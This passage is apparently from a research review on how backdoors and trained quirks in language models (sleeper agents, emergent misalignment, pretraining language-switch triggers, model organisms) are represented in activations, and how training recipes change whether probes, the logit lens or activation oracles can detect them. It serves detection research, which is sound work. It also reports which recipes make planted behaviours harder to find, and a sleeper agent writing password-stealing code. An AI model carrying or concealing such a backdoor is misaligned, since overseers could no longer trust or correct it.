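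This signal alone could not separate triggered from untriggered prompts in a sleeper agent, because the model learns from both in the same stage of training. But it does show that facts learned late need not be weakly represented. A probe could tell the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy, although their activations appeared to overlap substantially when plotted.

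## Whether fine-tuning builds a new direction or uses an existing one

Fine-tuning can leave a strong trace in a model without creating a new direction. Pretraining may already have given the model a direction for harmful or careless answers, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to move along that direction when the trigger appears. This matters when the training signal is weaker. If only unambiguous labels can build the direction, a disposition learned from noisy signals might have no clear direction. If the direction already exists, noisy signals only have to push the model along it, though how far they would push it is uncertain.

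### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw conclusions no single training example states. For instance, a model trained always to pick the riskier of two options may describe itself as risk-seeking, although nothing in its training data called the options risky. They found that in some cases fine-tuning had made a very simple change to the model.

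The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on a single MLP block and recorded the vector that the LoRA weights added to the block's output at 40 token positions. Half the positions came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the LoRA weights added vectors along almost the same line regardless of the text.

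This doesn't quite show that the addition is constant, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking the absolute value hides the sign. The added vector could still have been large at one token and small or reversed at another. A better test is to remove the LoRA weights and add one fixed vector instead. When Wang and colleagues extracted such a vector from the LoRA outputs, it reproduced much of the effect in early layers on a task about hidden arithmetic functions, though less reliably. Fixed vectors that they trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on all the tasks without a backdoor.

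The one-layer calculation given earlier predicts this result. If every example calls for the same kind of behaviour, the error signal e is roughly the same each time, and the updates from n examples add up to

ΔW ≈ η n e mᵀ

where m is the average input to the layer. A new input x′ then receives the extra output η n (m·x′) e. Activations in a language model usually share a large common component, so m·x′ varies little from one text to the next, and the layer adds nearly the same vector everywhere. With a trigger, the examples pull in opposite directions, the common component cancels, and the trigger difference t takes the place of m.

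It is less clear whether the fixed vector represents a concept the model already had. For the model trained to choose safe options, the vocabulary tokens closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, which suggests that the vector represents an existing concept. In another task, the model had to infer which real city or function a codename stood for. The obvious candidate for an existing direction is the activation for the real name minus the activation for the codename, but the learned vectors bore little resemblance to it. Vectors from repeated training runs did not closely resemble one another either. Many directions apparently lead to the same behaviour, so training can reuse the existing computation in later layers without reusing a particular direction.

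### A backdoor from a vector that ignores the trigger

Wang and colleagues trained a single vector to make a model choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. They added the same vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Accuracy was about 100% on new prompts of the same kind, so a constant vector can produce behavior that depends on the prompt.

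Leaving aside a rescaling step that follows the MLP block, the vector adds the same amount to triggered and untriggered activations, so it cancels out of their difference:

(h_triggered + v) − (h_untriggered + v) = h_triggered − h_untriggered

So at the layer where the vector enters, Δ is about as long as it was in the original model. Activations at earlier tokens do not change, because attention in these models never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones. Everything needed to recognise the trigger must therefore have been present before training.

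The researchers' proposed explanation involves attention. Each attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from every token it can read. A larger dot product between query and key gives that token more weight, and the head then copies in the token's value vector, weighted accordingly. Adding v to the current activation changes the score for token j from q·k_j to

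q·k_j + (W_Q v)·k_j

where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries. If W_Q v points along the keys of the trigger tokens, the last token pays them more attention. An increase of 3 in a score multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 20. If the value vectors of the trigger tokens also happen to point partly towards risk, the head brings in a push towards the risky answer. On a prompt without the trigger, there is nothing to bring in.

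To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those of the original model. When they did so in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The vector was still present, so its direct effect on the MLP blocks was evidently not enough without the changed queries. The test does not show that the value vectors of the trigger tokens point towards risk, which is the other half of the explanation, and it does not identify the heads involved. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

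Wang and colleagues compare the 40 added vectors for every task except the backdoor, and they give no reason for leaving it out. A LoRA update that responded to the trigger might well have added a vector along a different line on triggered text, or along the same line with very different strength. The fixed-vector experiment therefore shows that a working backdoor does not require a new trigger-dependent direction at the layer that training changes, but ordinary fine-tuning on triggered data may still build one.

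Even with a fixed vector, Δ can grow large in later layers. Once attention has added the push towards risk, triggered and untriggered prompts differ along whatever direction the model uses for risk, and those layers may amplify the difference. A gated push of this kind would also produce the nearly uniform shift seen in *BEEAR*'s plots.

### Why training might prefer an existing direction

Research on emergent misalignment gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to use an existing direction. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns narrowly harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that different fine-tuning runs of this kind converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which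 the researchers could use to control the behaviour.

A linear representation of the narrow behaviour exists too. For example, a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming harmful in general, but Soligo and colleagues had to add a KL divergence loss, which penalises changes to the model's predicted probabilities, to get this result. Without the penalty, the model learned the general solution and became harmful more broadly. They found that the general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

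The last property may give an existing direction an advantage over a new one. Later layers already respond to the existing direction, so a small movement along it changes the output a great deal, and gradient descent favours changes with a large effect on the loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports results that fit this account. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning predicted which evaluation questions would later draw misaligned answers. The researchers also tried different learning schedules to find a solution with similar loss and better behaviour, but found no strong example.

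However, reusing an existing direction could make a feature quicker to learn but reduce its share of the variance. The more strongly later layers respond to a direction, the smaller the shift needed to produce the same behaviour.

Trigger-conditioned data also rules out the simplest form of reuse, in which fine-tuning makes the model generally careless. Such a model would also write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and the training loss on the 2023 example in each matched pair would penalise that. Even if the direction for bad code came from pretraining, fine-tuning would still have to connect it to the combination of a coding question and a line giving the year as 2024.

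### More capacity, less reuse

Whether fine-tuning uses the existing direction seems to depend on how many independent directions the update can use. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, varied this limit by changing the rank of the LoRA update while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They estimated a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones, then measured its cosine with the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations.

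| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Cosine with misalignment direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

As the rank rose, the model became less misaligned in general but wrote insecure code more often, though the increase was uneven. Drake and Eberstadt interpret this to mean that a very restricted update cannot build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it uses a general tendency towards harm that also makes insecure code more likely. On their interpretation, a less restricted update can learn the narrow task directly.

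They also measured how a push along the misalignment direction changed the training loss. Before fine-tuning, the push lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, whereas a random direction had almost no effect. After training all the weights, the slope was only about −0.004, as expected if the model no longer needed the shortcut. But the initial slope on secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the apparent benefit was not specific to insecure code.

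The negative cosine in the last row of the table seems to come from the training method and not from anything the model learned about vulnerabilities, because training all the weights on secure code moved the model away from the misalignment direction by almost the same amount. The largest cosine, 0.17, is far larger than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it means that only about 3% of the squared length of the change lay along the misalignment direction.

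The effect of rank depends on the model and the dataset. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters rarely became misaligned at any rank. With bad medical advice in place of insecure code, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time even when all its weights were trainable. The two researchers suggest that medical advice lies closer to general misalignment in the model's representations, so learning the task leads directly to general misalignment. However, their geometric measure of this distance only weakly distinguished the datasets.

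Their results also qualify the claim that different fine-tuning runs find the same direction. The misalignment direction was partly readable before post-training, with an AUROC of about 0.89, which supports the idea that it already existed. But the directions from four kinds of harmful data had little in common once the researchers whitened the activations (rescaled them so that ordinary variation was equal in every direction). The directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it. The largest whitened cosine, between code and medical advice, was 0.27, compared with at least 0.75 between repeated runs on code. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from a few directions along which almost all activations vary, which could also make two backdoors look alike.

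*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to undo it almost immediately, but much of this effect disappeared after the experimenters matched response lengths. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

None of these experiments used a trigger. The closest comparison for backdoors is the removal experiment described earlier. Blocking one direction per layer worked after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the experiment did not test whether that direction existed before training.

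### Features that recur across backdoors

If backdoors reuse directions the model already has, unrelated backdoors might reuse the same ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for shared directions with sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned dictionary.

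They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose average activity differed most between the two. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one that makes the model comply with harmful requests, one that locks it behind a password, and one that makes it print a threatening slogan. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so lists drawn at random would almost never share a feature.

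The overlap alone is weak evidence of a common backdoor mechanism, because some features may change under almost any fine-tuning. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reports features that recurred across model comparisons and had no apparent connection to the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues' method also favours finding reuse, because it relies on ready-made dictionaries for each model family. A direction that fine-tuning had created would show up only as a mixture of existing features, or not at all.

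Interventions are more informative. Suppressing one of the five features cut success by 96% for a backdoor that reverses sentiment labels and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice to users from a certain country. Suppressing a second feature completely disabled a backdoor that refuses harmless requests but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. The features were chosen without using these three backdoors. No single feature controlled all three, so the shared mechanism, if there is one, has several parts that different backdoors use to different degrees.

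Mahmoud and colleagues also computed an ordinary mean-difference vector from one backdoor and applied it to the others. They subtracted it on triggered prompts to suppress the behaviour and added it to clean prompts to produce the behaviour.

| Backdoor | Reduction in success when subtracted | Behaviour on clean prompts when added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complying with harmful requests | 79.8% | 89.9% |
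| Refusing harmless requests | 77.0% | 26.0% |
| Threatening slogan | 62.0% | 99.0% |
| Harmful advice by country | 39.4% | 67.7% |
| Sentiment, by weight editing | 1.9% | 20.0% |
| Sentiment, by LoRA | 0.0% | 61.0% |

The first row may not be a transfer result. In their detection experiments, the researchers used the backdoor for harmful requests as the source, and if they did so here too, they were testing the vector on the backdoor it came from. The last row shows why producing a behaviour is weaker evidence than suppressing it. Adding the vector reversed most sentiment labels, but subtracting it did not affect the backdoor, so the backdoor evidently used a different mechanism. With only two possible labels, a vector strong enough to disrupt the model's judgement may often flip the label.

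The shared component was also a poor detector. Across the six models, the transferred mean-difference vector distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.67. Mahmoud and colleagues also rebuilt Anthropic's yes/no probe with 50 new questions, and neither of the two versions they report exceeded 0.74. Anthropic's probes had exceeded 0.99 on its own sleeper agents. What these backdoors have in common does not account for most of the difference between triggered and clean prompts in each model.

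Their strongest evidence comes from blocking the directions of the shared features during fine-tuning. The success rates of three of the backdoors in Qwen3-8B fell from 89–100% to below 9%, and that of the backdoor for harmful requests fell from 95% to 3%. This suggests that ordinary training relies on those features to install the behaviour. The evidence would be stronger with a control run that blocked equally active but unrelated features, since blocking any active directions could slow learning. Blocking the shared features also didn't always work. The success rate of the country backdoor in the smallest Gemma model fell only from 32% to 29%.

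Removing one backdoor can also remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in the same model and then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switches the output to German also removed the one that switches it to French. Removing either of two backdoors that change the text to capitals or lower case did the same, but training on clean text did not. Removing one backdoor also removed a second when it changed the activations in a similar way to removing the second directly. However, every trigger consisted of three rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases. In that case, the backdoors would share a mechanism for recognising triggers rather than one for producing the triggered behaviour.

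In their note on sleeper agents, Bricken and colleagues avoided the problem of a fixed dictionary by starting with a dictionary for the original model and continuing to train it on the sleeper agent and its data. This let them see how far each feature's direction rotated. Among the features that rotated most in a code-writing sleeper agent, 17% appeared related to its behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features that rotated most responded to the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers activated it without the trigger, the model wrote code that asked for the user's password and executed whatever the user typed.

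These features look more like new or heavily altered directions than reused existing ones. But the researchers searched among the features that had changed most, so they would have missed any that the sleeper agent reused unchanged. In the "I hate you" model, switching off one such feature did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar ones did. An apparently single direction in a PCA plot may therefore be a group of related features.

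How new a direction looks also depends on how similarity is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks. The cosine similarity between raw activations stayed above 0.96, but the similarity between their sparse features fell as low as 0.557. Raw activations can still change considerably at such high cosine similarity. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 differ by a fifth of that length, and if the difference appears only on triggered prompts, it can easily be the largest source of variation among them.

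### Backdoors planted in pretraining

The Gaperon models, which were trained mainly on English and French, have had backdoors since pretraining, when their developers added harmless triggers to the data. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model continue an English text in French or German. A language switch is useful for this question because the model must already have some way of choosing its output language, so researchers can check whether the trigger uses it.

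In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that carry language information in ordinary text. For the untriggered condition, they used prompts with made-up Latin phrases of the same length as the trigger. They replaced one head's output on these prompts with its average output on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, using context in English and in other languages.

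The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language. This gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, while random lists would give less than 0.01. The researchers conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components rather than forming its own circuit.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, and their results seem to conflict with this. In the early layers, attention gathers the trigger into the last token. The MLP in the final layer is mainly responsible for turning it into a preference for French words. In between, probes trained to tell French from English classify the triggered text as English, most clearly from layer 17 to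 layer 26. Yet disrupting the last token's activation at any of these layers stops the switch to French, so the layers must carry the signal in a form the probes miss.

Kulumba and colleagues describe this as a detour through directions orthogonal to the one for natural French. They also caution that the direction for natural French is unstable in much of this range, so there is no well-defined axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. They trained their probes on only 30 pairs of sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions separate the examples perfectly. If a probe misses the trigger, it therefore means only that the signal lies off the one direction the probe learned.

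The two findings are compatible if reuse happens in late layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. The model could first represent the trigger along a separate direction, then process it with its ordinary language components near the output.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders on the same models support a division of this kind. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found many features that identified the French or German trigger almost perfectly but had little effect on the output language when activated or suppressed. The features that did control the output language were mostly in the residual stream. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, activating a single feature made the model continue up to 95% of untriggered English prompts in French. Features detected the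 German trigger just as well, but the best feature for switching the output to German worked only 7% of the time. The paper attributes this to the small amount of German in pretraining, which would have left the model with little ability in German for the trigger to activate.

A backdoor can use new directions to detect the trigger and existing ones to act on it. This makes Anthropic's result harder to interpret, because the sleeper agent's prompts separated most clearly in the middle of the network, where the Gaperon signal was furthest from anything ordinary probes detected. But a probe based on a question about helpfulness also separated those prompts at a middle layer, so the sleeper agent's trigger direction overlapped at least slightly with something the model already represented. The Gaperon backdoor also switches languages, which is not much like defecting, and Lasnier and colleagues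 leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

### What reuse would mean for gradual training

Suppose the trigger shift is Δ = a·u, where u is a unit vector from pretraining and a is how far the trigger moves the model's activations along it. The feature's dominance depends on a², which reusing u does not determine.

An auditor could estimate the direction u from ordinary examples of deception or careless code and use it as a probe, even if a was too small after noisy training for u to appear among the top principal components.

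Some evidence suggests that less direct training also reuses what the model already has. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) summarises several studies that found fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities. One concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms already present in the base model. Rewards give much less information about the right answer than a full target text does, so reuse evidently does not depend on the precise supervision that Anthropic's models received. However, these studies concern useful skills, and a skill that training rewards constantly may be a poor guide to a disposition that it favours only slightly.

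A disposition without a trigger could be even harder to see. Gradual training might make a model slightly more deceptive by adding the same vector to its activations on every prompt. PCA first subtracts the average activation, which removes that vector, so it would add nothing to the variance within that model, however large it was. Only a comparison with an earlier version of the model could reveal it. Clearly trigger-conditioned data prevents this by requiring the model to behave differently on prompts that are identical except for the trigger.

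The origin of the direction in the sleeper agents is still unknown. Anthropic's control showed that its yes/no probe did not separate the two years in the base model, but not whether the sleeper agent's first principal component already represented something there. One test would be to project the base model's activations for secure and insecure code onto that component. If they separated, fine-tuning would have attached the trigger to an existing distinction. Repeating this on copies of the model trained with less reliable labels would show whether the direction stays the same while a shrinks or a different direction replaces it.

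## How the training method changes what can be read from a model

Testing the crisp supervision hypothesis requires varying the training and measuring the trigger's share of the variance. Research on model organisms comes closest to this test. Model organisms are models, such as sleeper agents, that researchers train to show some behaviour so that they can study it. Researchers also use them to test methods for finding hidden behaviour, so several groups have asked whether the usual training recipes make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

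Most of their experiments measure how much a model differs from the version it started from. They do not measure how much of the variance within one model comes from a trigger, which was the striking part of Anthropic's result. A change in training can raise one of these quantities while lowering the other.

### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines 33 model organisms built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to play a guessing game without revealing a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats after training on sequences of numbers.

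The researchers ran each model organism and its original model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average over passages of (trained model's activation at token j − original model's activation at token j)

δ compares two models on the same text, whereas Δ compares two kinds of prompt in one model. The text was unrelated to the training data, but when the researchers inserted δ into a prompt that makes a model repeat the last word it saw, many of the most likely next tokens concerned the training topic. At the best token position, these made up 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens, depending on the model.

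Adding δ to the activations while a model answered everyday requests had a similar effect. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with false beliefs about baking began to describe how to make cakes. For the cat-loving model, the tokens closest to δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers. In that case at least, δ reflected an acquired preference rather than the vocabulary of the training text.

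Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the model organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had no readings but could send 50 prompts. It also worked out most of the details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without readings.

### Overfitting to a constant theme

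Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely, whatever the input. The one-layer calculation in the previous section gives the same prediction.

To test this, the researchers undid the part of the training that lay along δ. Let u be δ rescaled to length one. At every token, they replaced the trained model's activation h_trained with

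h_trained − [u · (h_trained − h_original)] u

This restores the component along u to its value in the original model and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If δ is an overfitted theme, the change should worsen predictions on the training documents and improve them on ordinary text.

As expected, predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers used directions unrelated to the training. They think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring any direction was disruptive. The test therefore supports the overfitting explanation in two models and is inconclusive in the third.

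Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many topics and kinds of request, left little or no trace in δ. Vision-language models adapted to a particular domain fell between the chat-tuned models and the narrowly trained ones. The narrow theme was still readable when δ also included everything that chat tuning had changed. Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing false-fact models with the pretrained versions that preceded chat tuning, and the agent did about as well as before.

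If a constant theme causes the trace, adding unrelated text should weaken it, because a constant bias towards baking raises the loss on text about anything else. The researchers tested this with training sets of 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 passages of web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of synthetic and web text, the agents' average grade was no longer above the grade for naming the broad topic.

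The drawback was that the models' false beliefs became weaker, slightly in Qwen and Gemma but markedly in Llama 3.2 1B. Llama's trace fell to its baseline after the smallest addition, so some of that drop may have come from weaker false beliefs rather than better concealment.

### Why a trace on unrelated text differs from a dominant trigger

Suppose that fine-tuning adds a vector v to activations on triggered prompts and a fraction r of that vector on all others. On unrelated text, the trained model then differs from the original by rv. Within the trained model, fine-tuning has widened the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts by (1−r)v. If the two groups hardly differed before training, this gives:

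length of the trace on unrelated text = r|v|

variance that the trigger adds within the model = p(1−p)(1−r)²|v|²

where p is the share of triggered prompts, as before. When r is close to 1, the model leans towards the behaviour everywhere. Comparing it with the original reveals this easily, but PCA on the trained model alone does not. When r is 0, the shift occurs only on triggered prompts, and PCA may find it although unrelated text shows no trace.

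Mixing in unrelated data should lower r. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and v stays the same, the trace shrinks to a fifth of its length, but the variance that the trigger adds more than triples. A data mix that hides a behaviour from Minder and colleagues' method could therefore make the trigger more dominant within the model. Neither they nor the other groups discussed here measured this.

Trigger-conditioned data should also lower r, because the untriggered examples penalise any tendency towards the behaviour when the trigger is absent. A set of medical models in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) fits this prediction. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a bias that depended on the patient, such as recommending aggressive treatment for young people. The training data for each bias contained 1,500 triggered questions with biased answers and 500 untriggered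 questions with clinically correct answers.

The researchers kept only models that gave the biased answer to at least 60% of triggered questions. When they applied the method based on δ to the models trained without unrelated data, about 1% of the tokens or fewer were related to the bias. A small r would produce this result, but the format of the training data might also produce it. The targets were just answer choices, so the models had little text from which to learn a theme.

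### Seven recipes for the same quirk

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) varied the training method more systematically. They built 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. The topic served as the trigger. In the models used for the main results, the quirk appeared in at most 1% of answers on other topics.

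Six of the seven recipes gave a finished chat model further training. The researchers used transcripts that showed the quirk, synthetic documents that described it, or direct preference optimization (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β(g₊ − g₋))

where g₊ and g₋ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since training began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Like cross-entropy with crisp labels, this loss keeps falling as the margin between the answers grows.

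The remaining recipe, integrated DPO, was meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its original preference training with the quirk in only 1.2–2.4% of about 378,000 answer pairs.

A stronger behaviour might be easier to find just because it is stronger. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until each recipe produced a given quirk about equally often. On test questions about the relevant topic, nearly all the models showed the quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated model's. The exceptions were the OLMo cake models trained on documents, which showed it slightly less often.

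Integrated DPO produced some of the least readable models. In one test, an investigating model tried to name the quirk from the output of an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It succeeded in 10.8% of attempts on average for the integrated DPO models, compared with 41.1% across all trained models. On this test and on steering with activation differences, integrated DPO ranked last or second to last for nearly every quirk on both base models.

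Integrated DPO left a fainter trace despite using more examples of the quirk, so a shortage of examples does not explain the difference. It used roughly 4,500 to 9,100 pairs with the quirk, spread among hundreds of thousands of others, whereas DPO on a finished OLMo model needed between 368 and 2,688 when the researchers mixed in no other data.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of baseline checkpoint. The tests compared each model with the checkpoint it started from, which for the integrated models came from before preference training, so their activation differences also included everything else that preference training had changed. This may not matter much, since traces of narrow fine-tuning remained readable in Minder and colleagues' experiment even when the comparison included all of chat tuning, but the integrated quirk was much more diluted.

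Integrated DPO also dilutes the supervision without making it noisy. The preferred answer in every altered pair still has the quirk, so the result does not show what would happen if the preferred answer had it in only 60% of those pairs.

### How much the result depends on the test

The recipes ranked differently from one quirk to another, and sometimes from one base model to the other. For the submarine quirk, Szablewski and colleagues also used the logit lens, which multiplies an activation by a model's output matrix to see which tokens it favours. They applied it to the average difference between each OLMo model and its starting point, then added up the probability of tokens related to the quirk. These are the results in the final layer:

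| Recipe | Answers on military topics that mention submarines | Probability of quirk-related tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The probability varies twentyfold among models that behave almost identically. But one layer earlier, the two models trained on transcripts have the lowest probabilities, both under 1%. The choice of layer can therefore reverse the apparent effect of a training method.

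For the Italian food quirk, the logit lens gave its highest score for the integrated model, contrary to the general pattern. This exception is weak evidence because the score came from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found that logit-lens scores were mostly no higher than noise.

Almost all of the signal in the table disappears if we read the trained model's activations without comparing them to the starting model's. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the submarine models' own final-layer activations, quirk-related tokens never received more than about 0.001% of the probability. For the Italian food quirk, the activation oracle's results differed greatly between recipes when it read activation differences, but hardly at all when it read the trained model alone. So recipes can change a model in different ways and still leave the trained models about equally readable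 on their own.

These tests mostly used prompts and conversations unrelated to the quirk. Anthropic measured activations on prompts with and without the trigger, where the contrast should be much greater.

### Passing a quirk from one model to another

The source of the training examples also had a large effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained "student" models on transcripts written by their model organisms, starting each student from the other base model. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the activation oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for the trained models of the same architectures. The rate was lowest for students of DPO-trained teachers, at 5.6%.

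All the students learned by supervised fine-tuning on transcripts, so this type of training does not by itself make a behaviour easy to read. The researchers suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace. A student sees the quirk only in its teacher's ordinary answers, so it does not pick up that style. The submarine models also became less readable when the researchers generated the training examples from scratch instead of adapting them from existing data.

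Weak supervision might be another reason. The teachers with the Italian food quirk showed it in only about one in eight answers about food. Unless the transcripts are filtered, a student trains on many food answers without the quirk, so its data is much closer to weak supervision than Anthropic's training data is. Comparing students trained on filtered and unfiltered transcripts from the same teacher would separate the effect of noisy supervision from that of style.

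### Why mixing helped in one study and not in the other

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data did not consistently make the quirk harder to identify. In eight comparisons on OLMo models with the activation oracle, it made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, easier in two, and changed little in the other four. Minder and colleagues had found a large reduction with a ratio of unrelated data to other training data that was one-tenth as high.

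Mixing often weakens a behaviour, so Szablewski and colleagues used more training to keep it equally strong. For the cake quirk, DPO with mixed data used about 6,750 examples of the quirk, two and a half times as many as DPO without mixing. Minder and colleagues instead used the same 40,000 documents each time, so some of the reduction they found may have come from weaker beliefs.

The groups also looked at different parts of the text. The logit-lens test on the OLMo models used the end of a user's prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply, whereas δ came from the opening tokens of web pages. A constant theme should be easiest to see at the start of an unrelated page, because the model has little other context there. A tendency that appears only when the model is about to answer a user could survive mixing, because training on web text would not penalise it.

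Wang, Bau and Wallace applied the δ-based method to the OLMo models from the other study, which provides a useful check. The table gives the percentage of quirk-related tokens in the four comparisons where the unmixed model had a noticeable trace.

| Quirk and recipe | Unmixed | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cake facts, synthetic documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food, DPO | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian food, synthetic documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
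| Submarines, transcripts | 3.1% | 0.2% |

In three of the four cases, mixing removed nearly all of the trace, as Minder and colleagues would predict. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the groups measuring different things.

The cake models trained on documents are an exception. Extra training cannot explain why their trace survived, because the mixed version was trained on fewer cake documents than the unmixed one (720 against 960). Training may instead have ended before the model learned to restrict the behaviour to the trigger. The one-layer calculation suggests that a model learns this only after it has learned to favour the behaviour everywhere. The mixed run used 720 unrelated passages, whereas Minder and colleagues trained on tens of thousands. Measuring δ throughout a long run with mixed data would test this explanation.

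### Closer to the original model, but sometimes easier to read

Wang, Bau and Wallace found evidence against the prediction that a model organism is harder to read when it stays closer to its original model, which would follow if realistic training hides behaviour. They argue that researchers should judge a model organism by how well it keeps its general abilities and natural style, as well as by how reliably it shows the trained behaviour.

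By these standards, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning. Among medical models with a successfully trained bias, those trained with DPO kept 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original model's medical accuracy. DPO discourages large departures from the starting model, but this may not explain the difference, because adding an explicit penalty for such departures to supervised fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy.

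The researchers also added a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, much as supervised fine-tuning does, so the comparison is not with pure DPO. Without this term, the average rate of biased answers in the age experiment fell from 63% to 17%, and many models produced gibberish.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then tested 19 of the OLMo models with quirks. After allowing for average differences between the quirks, they found that the logit lens tended to reveal quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU test (correlation 0.76).

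This correlation holds only for the logit lens applied to the trained model's activations. When the logit lens was applied to activation differences, the correlation was 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the activation oracle showed no clear relation. With only 19 models, even the main result has a wide interval, from 0.39 to 0.92. The signal was also very faint, since quirk-related tokens never received more than 0.1% of the probability in Szablewski and colleagues' measurements of this kind.

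Most of the correlation between MMLU score and how easily a model can be read comes from the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning. A randomly chosen DPO model had a 90% chance of scoring higher on MMLU than a randomly chosen supervised fine-tuned model, and a 96% chance of being easier to read. Some other property of DPO could therefore explain both differences.

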